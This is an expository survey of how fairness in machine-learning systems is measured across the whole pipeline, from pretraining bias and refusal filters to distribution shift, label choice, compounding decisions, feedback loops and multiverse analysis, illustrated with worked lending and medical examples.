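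An invented example shows why a model's internal bias does not always affect its results. Suppose a classifier labels someone a surgeon if their biography scores above zero, and its internal bias adds 0.5 for men and subtracts 0.5 for women. If a biography describes years of operations and scores 4 before this adjustment, the total is 4.5 for a man and 3.5 for a woman, and the classifier labels both correctly. If a vague biography scores 0.2, the totals are 0.7 and −0.3, and the classifier labels only the man a surgeon. The internal bias is the same in both cases, but it changes the label only when the biography is vague.

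Researchers often use different sentences, words and scales for each measurement, which adds to the confusion. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) used the same measure for both. The researchers had four models decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often a model chose that worker when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this for the model's raw predictions and for its answers when the same sentences were presented as multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for every model.

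This is strong evidence that the pattern of bias persists when people ask the question differently. But the two tests used the same model and the same sentences, so they provide little evidence about fine-tuning for a new task. A high correlation also does not mean that the amount of bias stayed the same, since the correlation would be 1 even if the bias for every occupation fell by half. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model tested, average bias fell from 22% in the raw predictions to 10% in answers to direct questions.

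The study also supports the point about vague biographies. In Llama 3 70B's raw predictions, average bias was 38% for ambiguous sentences and under 6% for sentences where only one reading made sense. On separate questions about other traits, correlations ranged from at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status to at least 0.42 for nationality. Sivakumar and colleagues also tested instructions designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

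### Captions and prompts in image models

The evidence on image models is broadly similar. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of bias transfer in the image-and-text model CLIP, describes earlier work in which bias from pre-training affected vision models only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. Another study found that pre-training bias had no effect.

Image generators raise a further difficulty because they are trained on images with captions, while users supply only a prompt. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of engineers, half of them women. People tend to mention what they find unusual, so 400 captions for the women's pictures say "female engineer" and 100 say just "engineer". For the men's pictures, 100 captions say "male engineer" and 400 say just "engineer".

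A user now asks for "an engineer". Of the 500 pictures with that plain caption, 100 show women, so a generator that reproduced its data perfectly would show women 20% of the time. That appears to be a drop from the 50% share in the whole dataset, but it is the same as the share among pictures whose captions match the prompt.

To balance this dataset, someone would therefore need to balance the plain captions or rewrite the others. Real generators also apply what they learn from one caption to others, so the result would be less exact. But a claim that a generator amplifies bias is hard to interpret unless the researcher compares prompts with similar captions.

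### One model, opposite verdicts

The wording of prompts matters just as much in tests of finished chatbots. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, by asking it for four kinds of text about Christian and Muslim men and women working as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers. They varied the wording, the random seed and the amount of randomness in the model's word choices, and collected 3,200 texts. The table shows how many texts contained a word from a list of stereotypes, such as "submissive", "aggressive" or "traditional".

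| Type of text | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of a job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 6.0 points |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 9.5 points |
| Account of a workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 11.5 points |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 3.5 points |

An auditor who flagged any rate above 5% would flag every group after testing stories and none after testing HR memos. The same auditor would flag only Christian men after testing job profiles, and only Muslim men and women after testing workplace incidents.

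The high rates for stories may be due more to the nature of stories than to prejudice. The list includes "quiet" and "emotional", which a story could use innocently, and the stories were longer than the other texts. Comparing groups within the same type of text partly avoids this problem. The gap between groups was widest for workplace incidents, even though stories had much higher rates. Each percentage in the table comes from only 200 texts, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

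Vladimirova and colleagues also tested a commercial Mistral model through the company's online service. They gave it a hint about hobbies and asked it to guess whether Philippe or Elena was the top manager. When word choices were set to have little randomness, the model picked Elena in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. With more randomness, it picked Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. They argue that developers should publish such test settings with their results, in a standard document they call a Fairness Card.

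### How refusals can add a disparity

The served system, the whole product that people use, can also refuse requests. Vladimirova and colleagues cite Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), who found that safety rules led language models to refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation involved. A filter can therefore create a disparity even when the underlying model treats groups equally.

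Suppose a model would give good answers to 90% of requests about each of two groups, A and B. The developer adds a filter that blocks 2% of requests about A and 15% of those about B, regardless of how good the answer would have been. Out of 1,000 requests about each group, users get 882 good answers about A and 765 about B. The filter has created a gap of almost 12 percentage points, although the model has not changed.

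Vladimirova and colleagues say that many audits leave out refusals. In this example, such an audit would count 882 good answers out of 980 for A and 765 out of 850 for B. Both rates are 90%, so the audit would show no gap.

Filters can unintentionally block some groups' requests more often than others', because names, dialects and religious terms are linked to particular groups. The hate speech detectors in Jin and colleagues' experiments flagged harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups, and a filter built on such a detector would block those sentences. The Qwen test could not show this effect, because the model refused at most one request in 800 for any group. The model ran on the researchers' own computers with a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, so a company that added its own filter would need to test the model and filter together.

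## What changes when a model is put to use?

Adding a filter can change a product's fairness without changing the model. Fairness can also change when the company alters nothing, because different people start to use the product or because users' circumstances change. Even without these changes, the product may be unfair because the developer tested the model against the wrong target, or because the model's decisions produce unfair results when combined with decisions made elsewhere.

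### Two ways for a base rate to fall

In testing, the lender's model approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and half of each group would repay. Suppose the share of B who would repay then falls to 30%, and the lender keeps using the same model. The effect on fairness depends on why the share fell.

The mix of applicants may change. A new advertisement might attract more people from B who would default, without changing the distribution of features among those who would default or among those who would repay. B's true and false positive rates then stay at 0.6 and 0.1. If 30% of B's applicants would now repay, its approval rate becomes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. The gap in approval rates between the groups widens from 15 to 25 percentage points, but the gap in true positive rates stays at 30 points.

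Rents might instead rise, causing two in five of the people in B who would have repaid to default, whether or not they draw a regular salary. The model uses only salary, and nobody's salary has changed, so it still approves 35% of B. But more of the people it approves will default.

| Group B | As tested | Different applicants | Rising rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
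| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Approved | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Approved people who would repay | 86% | 72% | 51% |

When the applicants are different, the demographic parity gap grows but the equalized-odds gaps stay the same. A gap in false positive rates appears when rents rise, with no change in the demographic parity gap.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result behind the first case. If the distribution of features stays the same within each combination of group and label, error rates cannot change, however much the base rates do, but approval rates and predictive parity can. This assumption is easiest to believe when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The paper also lists credit risk as an example, but the case of rising rents shows how the assumption can fail there.

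The assumption has a practical benefit, because it lets a lender estimate a group's new base rate before any loans come due. Rearranging the formula for the approval rate gives

base rate = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For the new mix of applicants, the formula gives a base rate of (0.25 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.3, which is correct. The lender could then choose new cut-offs to restore demographic parity, and Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that does this with more refined estimates. When rents rise, however, the approval rate is still 35%, so the formula gives a base rate of 50% when the true one is 30%. The lender would see no sign of this error until people defaulted.

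A model that satisfies demographic parity in testing will usually lose it when base rates change, even if they change equally in both groups. The careless lender approved half of each group, with true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for A but 0.6 and 0.4 for B. If both base rates fall from 50% to 30%, the lender approves 34% of A and 46% of B. This example contradicts Asiaee and Aryan's remark that parity survives when base rates change in the same proportion in every group. They correctly prove that a useful model keeps parity only if the changes in base rates exactly offset the differences in how strongly each group's approval rate responds to them. To keep parity here, B's base rate would have to fall by four times as many percentage points as A's.

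By contrast, a change in the groups' shares alone doesn't change any gap between them. If B grows from half of all applicants to 80%, only the lender's overall approval rate changes, from 42.5% to 38%. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a model as satisfying demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. The demographic parity gap equals the most the overall rate can change as one group's share goes from none to all. The paper's training method therefore has guarantees that hold for any mix of groups, but not for a change within a group, such as the rise in rents.

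### What happened at other hospitals

Some of the best evidence on real shifts comes from medicine, where researchers can test a model trained at one hospital on patients from another. The changes they find are rarely as simple as the two cases above.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On held-out cases from the same service, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

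They then tested what had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Even among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one country than in the other. The photographs also differed after accounting for age, sex and condition. For example, among women over 65 with one common type of growth, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US, though this comparison involved only 18 Colombian cases. No standard guarantee covers a simultaneous shift in patient demographics, how common conditions are, and the photographs.

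In the second case, the model stayed in the same hospital system but moved to a different kind of ward. It predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients from general units and tested it on patients from cardiac units. The model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other patients in the general units, but better for them than for others in the cardiac units. A report giving only the largest gap in accuracy between age groups would not show this change, because that gap was about 7 points in both places.

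Correcting the model before moving it to the cardiac units made it less fair there. The researchers adjusted its outputs to equalize odds across age groups in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The correction fitted the pattern of errors in the general units, which differed from the pattern in the cardiac units.

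Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method, its settings and the random seed. They tested the models on Boston patients and on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was far less predictable. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs with sex and race combined, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had only weak positive ones.

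An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), compares one model's performance at Stanford and in Boston. The model identified X-rays with no sign of disease, so a false positive meant telling a sick patient that nothing was wrong. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The hospitals' patients also differed, with about 40% of the Boston X-rays showing no disease, compared with 10% of those from Stanford.

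A hospital choosing among models can seldom test them all on its own patients first. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal representations encoded the least information about patients' age, race and sex were often the fairest in new settings. How little a model encodes about these attributes is a more useful guide than its fairness gap at the original hospital, though it does not always identify the fairest model.

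### Ten years in the same hospitals

Even a model that doesn't change is used on new people over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on 2013 surgery records from hospitals for US military veterans. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The researchers checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on more than 1.5 million operations.

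The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. For pneumonia, the gap between Black and white patients also widened. Accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients.

Hospitals often respond to such a decline by updating the model, so Davis and colleagues ran a second version of each model with a system that recalibrated it whenever the predicted risks stopped matching the actual rates in the whole population. This happened twice for the death model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. The updates returned the accuracy gap between women and men to about its original size for readmission and partly closed it for death. In the pneumonia model, they narrowed neither this gap nor the gap by race that had opened.

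One of the fairness improvements was undesirable. The gap between men and women narrowed because the original pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. Updating the model helped men most, so the gap returned. An evaluator who tracked only the gap would therefore prefer the model that had not been updated. Men made up 91% of the patients, so an alarm based on the model's performance across the whole population mostly reflects its performance for men.

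### The right answer to the wrong question

A model can also pass every test against its labels and still be unfair if the labels measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the best-known case. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one widely used algorithm's scores, along with medical records and costs, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

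Without using race, the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, including those with the highest scores. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The same scores were badly skewed as a measure of illness. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe disease in Black patients than in white patients with the same score. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost necessarily understated how ill Black patients were.

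To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could make exactly these replacements, because they depend on knowing how ill people turned out to be.

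A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
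| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last, without any reweighting or fairness penalty. The developer chooses the label at the start of the pipeline, and a test that compares predictions with that label cannot detect a mistake in the choice.

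The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients get fewer diagnoses as well as less care, the count understates their illness too, and the real disparity is larger. The blood tests are less affected by this problem, but they cover only people who were tested.

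Researchers have since looked for ways to detect bad labels early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same problem and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But AEquity can only choose among recorded labels.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines why the choice of features also matters. Suppose two equally ill patients live at different distances from a clinic, and the one who lives further away goes less often. Distance then helps predict cost, so adding it as a feature makes a model better at predicting cost but worse at finding people who need help.

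### When decisions combine

Many decisions involve several steps, and disparities can compound across them. Suppose an employer screens applications with one model and scores video interviews with another, and each passes 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.8 at each step, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the two steps act independently within each group, 25% of A and 16% of B pass both, and the ratio falls to 0.64. With a third such step, it would fall to 0.51.

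The final ratio can be better or worse if passing one step is related to passing the other. If the same people pass both steps, the final rates are 50% for A and 40% for B, and the ratio is still 0.8. If the same people pass both steps in A but nobody in B passes both, the employer hires nobody from B. You can't tell these cases apart from each step's pass rates among all applicants.

When a person needs only one success, the ratio improves. If the two models belong to different lenders and a customer applies to both, 75% of A and 64% of B get at least one loan, a ratio of 0.85. But the gap in percentage points widens, from 10 for one decision to 11. When both successes are necessary, the gap narrows to 9. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether combining the decisions made matters worse if one compares ratios and the other compares gaps.

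*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies such combinations in general, mostly using individual fairness, which compares people instead of groups. Individual fairness requires a measure of how different two people are for a given task, and their chances of a positive decision may differ by no more than that measure. Two equally qualified people must therefore have equal chances.

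Their main theorem concerns tasks that compete for the same person, such as showing ads for two advertisers who want the same space on a web page. They prove that for any two such tasks with non-trivial measures of difference, there are classifiers that are each fair alone but unfair in combination, whatever rule decides which one wins.

The proof is easy to follow in the simplest case, where one advertiser always wins. Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and the employer's fair classifier would show each of them its advertisement with a probability of 0.8. A grocery service outbids the employer whenever it wants the space. It bids for Ana 75% of the time and for Beth 25% of the time, which is fair by its own measure because Ana buys more groceries online. The probability of seeing the job advertisement is then

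Ana: (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.2,

Beth: (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.6.

Both advertisers behaved fairly, yet Beth is three times as likely as Ana to hear about the job. An audit of the employer's classifier would find nothing wrong. The theorem shows only that some combinations of fair classifiers are unfair, but Dwork and Ilvento argue that the problem is common in practice. They cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some people's attention.

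They also give a remedy that leaves both classifiers unchanged. The website first picks one of the two advertisers at random, without looking at the person, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. With even odds, Ana and Beth each see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But the advertising space is left empty more often, which gives a website that earns money from advertisements a strong reason to refuse. The probability of seeing any advertisement falls from 95% to 77.5% for Ana and from 85% to 52.5% for Beth.

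Decisions about different people can also depend on one another. If a company considers candidates in order and stops when it has filled the post, later candidates may never be considered, however fairly it judges each one. People with friends at the company tend to hear about openings first and so apply early. The company can solve this by waiting until everyone has applied and then shuffling the candidates before judging them.

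Comparing outcomes across groups can still miss unfairness. An employer might confirm that its advertisements reach men and women, and each racial group, at equal rates. But if advertisers of baby products outbid it for parents, parents of a particular race and sex may rarely see the job, and the employer may not be allowed to ask who is a parent. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot establish that a system is fair. Nor can it establish that a system is unfair, because components that look unfair can sometimes be combined into a fair whole.

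### When people act on the scores

A person often reviews a model's decisions. Suppose the lender's staff review refusals and approve half of the creditworthy applicants the model turned down. If they do this equally well in both groups, the true positive rate rises from 0.9 to 0.95 for A and from 0.6 to 0.8 for B, which narrows the gap from 30 to 15 percentage points. If they review refusals only for A, the gap grows to 35 points.

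The hospital data give a rare view of what people actually did. Patients above the 55th percentile of the algorithm's scores went to their own doctor, who received further information and decided whether to suggest the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who finally enrolled with several simulated alternatives of the same size:

| How patients enter the programme | Share who are Black |
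|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted illness overall | 29.2% |

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias. This may overstate their effect, because actual enrolment differed from the random simulation by less than one percentage point, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Only about 1,300 records involved enrolment, so chance could easily produce a difference this small. Administrative rules, such as which clinics took part, also affected who enrolled.

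If doctors had consistently chosen the sicker patients from among those with similar scores, the Black share would have risen by almost eight percentage points, as the third row of the table shows. At least some of the information doctors needed was in the records, because the researchers found it there with their own model.

Doctors are also poorly placed to notice that a score is biased. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that they see patients one at a time and cannot judge how well a score works across a population. It gives the example of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. If staff did not recognize failures on that scale, they would be unlikely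 to notice that, at the same score, patients in one group were slightly sicker than patients in another.

### When outputs become training data

A model's outputs can also affect the next model, because developers collect training data from the web, and a growing share of that data comes from earlier models. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines when this makes a bias grow without limit and when the bias stabilizes.

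They give the example of a program that tags photographs. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women in hospital uniforms, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. The most accurate model tags every such woman as a nurse, because that is right two times in three. Some users post their photographs with these tags, and the developer collects them to train the next version. If each round adds 300 photographs tagged by people and 600 tagged by the model, 89% of the new photographs are tagged as nurses, and the share in the whole dataset moves towards that figure.

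A model that instead tagged a random two thirds of the women as nurses would reproduce the dataset's proportions but be right less often, about 56% of the time. Random tagging may be acceptable for photographs, but few people would want a bank to decide their loan this way.

The main theorem gives a limit. Suppose each new model's bias exceeds that of its own training data by at most δ, and each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. Then however many rounds there are, the model's bias differs from the bias in the original human labels by at most

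δ × (m + k) / m.

One can see where this comes from by asking when the loop would stop moving. Let the human labels have a bias of b and the accumulated data a bias of d, so that the model's is d + δ. The data stop changing when new examples have the same average bias as old ones:

d = [m × b + k × (d + δ)] / (m + k).

Solving this gives d = b + δ × k/m. The model adds another δ, which makes the total excess δ × (m + k)/m. If a model exaggerates a gap by 2 points and people label one new example in five, the gap can end up 10 points wider than in the human labels. The excess is limited to 4 points if people label half of the new examples, and has no limit if they label none.

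Small amounts of bias amplification therefore matter more when a developer retrains on a model's outputs. The experiments are consistent with this. The loop was stable on small images with skewed classes, where models closely reproduced the mix of labels in their training data. Gender bias grew considerably on imSitu, a collection of labelled actions in which earlier researchers had found strong amplification. For text generators, toxicity and repetition increased over the rounds, but much less when the generator picked words at random according to their probabilities than when it searched for the most probable text.

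Developers can act on either part of the formula. To reduce δ, Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted a language model to its data, because classifiers that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce its mix of labels. This made the search for probable text much more stable. To increase the human share, developers can filter out a model's own output. Taori and Hashimoto note that Google researchers began to watermark machine translations to recognize them later.

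The limit depends on the assumption that the model may change the labels but not which cases turn up. This assumption holds better for photographs than for loans, because a lender learns outcomes only for the people it approves. In the two-group example, those are 250 people in A, of whom 225 repaid, and 175 in B, of whom 150 repaid. The base rates in this new dataset are 90% and 86%, which looks nearly fair. But the dataset contains nobody without a salary, so it has none of the 100 creditworthy people in B whom the model refused. A new model would be trained on records with no evidence that such people exist. The lender can get that evidence only by approving some applicants without a salary and seeing who repays.

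## How can an evaluation cover the whole pipeline?

The lender's dataset looked perfectly fair, the model refused four times as many creditworthy people in B as in A, and the records of approved borrowers looked nearly fair again. All three measurements were correct, and an evaluation of the whole pipeline has to connect them and find the choices that caused the gap in refusals.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, by Black, Naidu and colleagues, outlines a way to evaluate the whole pipeline. A team that finds an unfair result looks for choices anywhere in the pipeline that might have contributed, such as which label or features to use. It tries alternatives, retrains the model and measures fairness again, and it keeps testing after launch. Existing research offers little help with this. Black and colleagues found about 300 papers on fairness at particular stages, and only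 17% of them offer a way to measure whether a given choice will cause unfairness later.

### Stating the harm and the population

Finding the cause of a harm is difficult even for people with some training. Black and colleagues gave a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline to 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. The students then chose a field and tried to explain a harm in it. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more. A team studying child welfare suggested that a tool harmed Black communities because it recorded race in only three categories, although this could not plausibly have caused the harm. Students studying organ transplants disagreed about whether their model predicted who should receive an organ or who would actually receive one.

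Stating the harm precisely prevents some of this confusion. The lender could write, "Among people who apply to this bank next year and would repay, we refuse those in B more often than those in A." The measure is then the gap in true positive rates. The population is next year's applicants to this bank, so the lender would need some justification for using test data from another bank or an earlier decade. If the lender were instead worried that B receives too little credit overall, it would compare approval rates.

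The evaluator should also question the label at this point, as the hospital algorithm case showed. Black and colleagues cite research on choosing taxpayers to audit, in which predicting how much tax a person had misreported selected very different people from predicting whether the amount exceeded a threshold. To prompt such checks, they propose Pipeline Cards, a list of questions about each stage for developers to answer in writing. The questions include how the label relates to the real goal, whether it is equally valid for everyone, and what alternatives there are to building a model.

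### Using the same definition at every stage

The next step is to measure each stage with the same formula wherever possible. Suppose again that loan officers overturn one in five of the model's approvals in B and none in A, whether or not the applicant would repay. The lender's results are:

| Stage | Positive rate, A | Positive rate, B | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
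| Labels | 50% | 50% | 0 points | Not defined |
| Model's predictions | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 30 points |
| Final decisions | 50% | 28% | 22 points | 42 points |

Each column uses the same definition throughout, so reading down it shows where a gap grows. The last column shows the harm that the lender wrote down, and nearly a third of that harm arises after the model has produced its output.

An evaluation should measure the effects of data preparation separately. Suppose the lender starts with 500 people in each group, half of whom would repay, and matches them to a credit bureau's records. The matching fails for 20 people in A, ten of whom would repay, and for 100 people in B, 80 of whom would repay. B's share of the data falls only from 50% to 45%, but its base rate falls from 50% to 42.5%, while A's is unchanged. Counting the people in each combination of group and label after every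 step reveals the change in B's base rate, which group shares alone would not show.

The open-source tool mlinspect automates part of this work for pipelines written with common Python libraries. It works out the sequence of operations from the code, tracks each group's share of the data after each operation, even if a step has deleted the group column, and flags large changes. Such a tool can find the lender's faulty match, but it can't measure how much the match will affect a model. Black and colleagues found no tool in papers up to 2022 that both helps developers trace how their data preparation choices affect fairness and suggests remedies.

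### Changing one stage at a time

To find out whether the faulty match matters, the lender can repair it, retrain the model, and keep everything else the same. But repairing the data may raise everyone's scores, so that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 approves 50% of applicants instead of 40%. The gap may then change only because the lender approves more people. The lender should compare the two versions at the same overall approval rate if it has money for a fixed number of loans, or at the same cut-off if that is how it makes decisions in practice.

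Random variation can also look like an effect. Suppose the gap varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the lender trains n models with each version of the data. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.03 × √(2/n).

With five seeds, the standard error is 0.019, so an apparent improvement of 0.02 could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 18 seeds per version.

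Training with more seeds does not make up for a test set that is too small. If the test set has 100 creditworthy people from B and the true positive rate is 0.6, the standard error of that rate is about 0.05, however many models the lender trains. Every model is tested on the same 100 people, so averaging over models cannot show how they would perform on a different 100. The lender needs enough training runs and enough people from each group in the test set.

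### Sharing the credit between two fixes

Changing one stage at a time can still mislead an evaluator, because fixes at different stages can conflict. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.12. Fixing only the data lowers it to 0.09, fixing only the approval thresholds lowers it to 0.04, and fixing both lowers it to 0.06. The data fix therefore lowers the gap by 0.03 on its own, but raises it by 0.02 if the threshold fix is already in place.

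One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It averages each fix's contribution over every order in which the evaluator could add the fixes. For fix i out of n fixes, it is

Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ gap(S) − gap(S and i) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other fixes, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of fixes in S. With two fixes, this is the average over two orders:

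| Order of adding the fixes | Reduction from data fix | Reduction from threshold fix | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fix first | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Threshold fix first | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.06 |

The credits always add up to the total reduction, and they do not depend on an arbitrary choice of order. But they can mislead when averaged. The data fix reduces the gap by 0.03 when used alone and increases it by 0.02 when added to the threshold fix, yet its credit of 0.005 makes it look harmless and slightly useful. The average also doesn't show that the best choice is the threshold fix alone, so a team deciding what to launch should look at all four gaps.

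Analysis of variance shows some of the information lost in the Shapley value. It measures how much of the variation among the four gaps comes from each choice and how much comes from their interaction. Here the threshold fix accounts for 82%, the data fix for less than 1%, and the interaction for 17%. An evaluator who saw a large interaction would know not to judge the data fix by its average effect.

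The direction of the gap matters too. Suppose A's approval rate minus B's is 0.12 at first and 0.09 with the data fix. The threshold fix might overshoot, making the difference −0.04 on its own and −0.06 with both fixes. As before, adding the data fix to the threshold fix widens the gap from 0.04 to 0.06. But here the data fix shifts the difference in B's favour both times, by 0.03 without the threshold fix and 0.02 with it. The two fixes do not conflict, and a milder threshold fix would solve the problem. If B were still behind by 0.04 and 0.06, the data fix would be undoing part of the threshold fix's effect. The lender therefore needs to record each group's rates, not just the size of the gap.

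These methods also attribute none of the unfairness to a choice that nobody varied. If an evaluator of the hospital algorithm had tried new features, models and cut-offs but kept cost as the label, they would have wrongly divided the whole effect among those three choices.

### Thousands of reasonable pipelines

Most teams make many more than two choices. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapts multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. Psychologists developed it because researchers could reach very different conclusions from the same data.

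The case study used US census data to predict whether low-income people under 65 had public health insurance. The researchers listed nine choices that developers often make without much thought, such as whether to group ages into bands, which type of model to use, and where to set the cut-off. Each choice had two to five options, and combining them gave 61,440 pipelines. The researchers measured fairness by the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. When there are more than two groups, each gap is the largest difference between any pair.

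The results covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. Fairness was only weakly correlated with performance (0.15 between the gap and F1), and many models with similar F1 scores had very different gaps.

Simson and colleagues then used analysis of variance to see which choices mattered. The split between training and test sets mattered most, explaining 37.5% of the variation. The split could be random or keep the proportions of labels, racial groups or both the same in the two sets. The cut-off explained 8.1% by itself, and its interaction with the split explained another 31.3%, so a team that varied one choice at a time would have missed much of the cut-off's effect.

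The split matters a surprising amount given how little it changes the training data. This may be because some racial groups were tiny. The smallest made up about 0.01% of the data, or about three people in a test set of 30,000. If different splits put different people from that group in the test set, the largest gap could change completely. The researchers found similar importance scores when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, but this does not rule out the explanation, because the scores measure how much a choice matters, not which option is fairest.

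### One model with many scores

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the models the same and changed only the tests. They compared all racial groups separately or combined every minority into one group. They kept or dropped small groups, and they used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or people who were not in the military. Together, these choices gave 28 ways to test each model.

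For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the original test and a perfect 0 under another. The researchers use the term "fairness hacking" for picking a test to make a model look fair.

Tiny groups probably also explain much of this variation, since one or two people can determine the gap, as in the COMPAS data. But combining all minorities can hide a real gap, as Simson and colleagues found. A developer should therefore report each group's size and a range of uncertainty, and say when a group is too small to judge. Dropping the group without comment is the worst option, because readers will assume the test covered it.

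The best protection against selective reporting is for the developer to choose the test before seeing any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. The developer can then publish that test's score alongside scores from other reasonable tests. An outsider still has to check that no reasonable test is missing, since a developer could leave out those on which the system scored badly.

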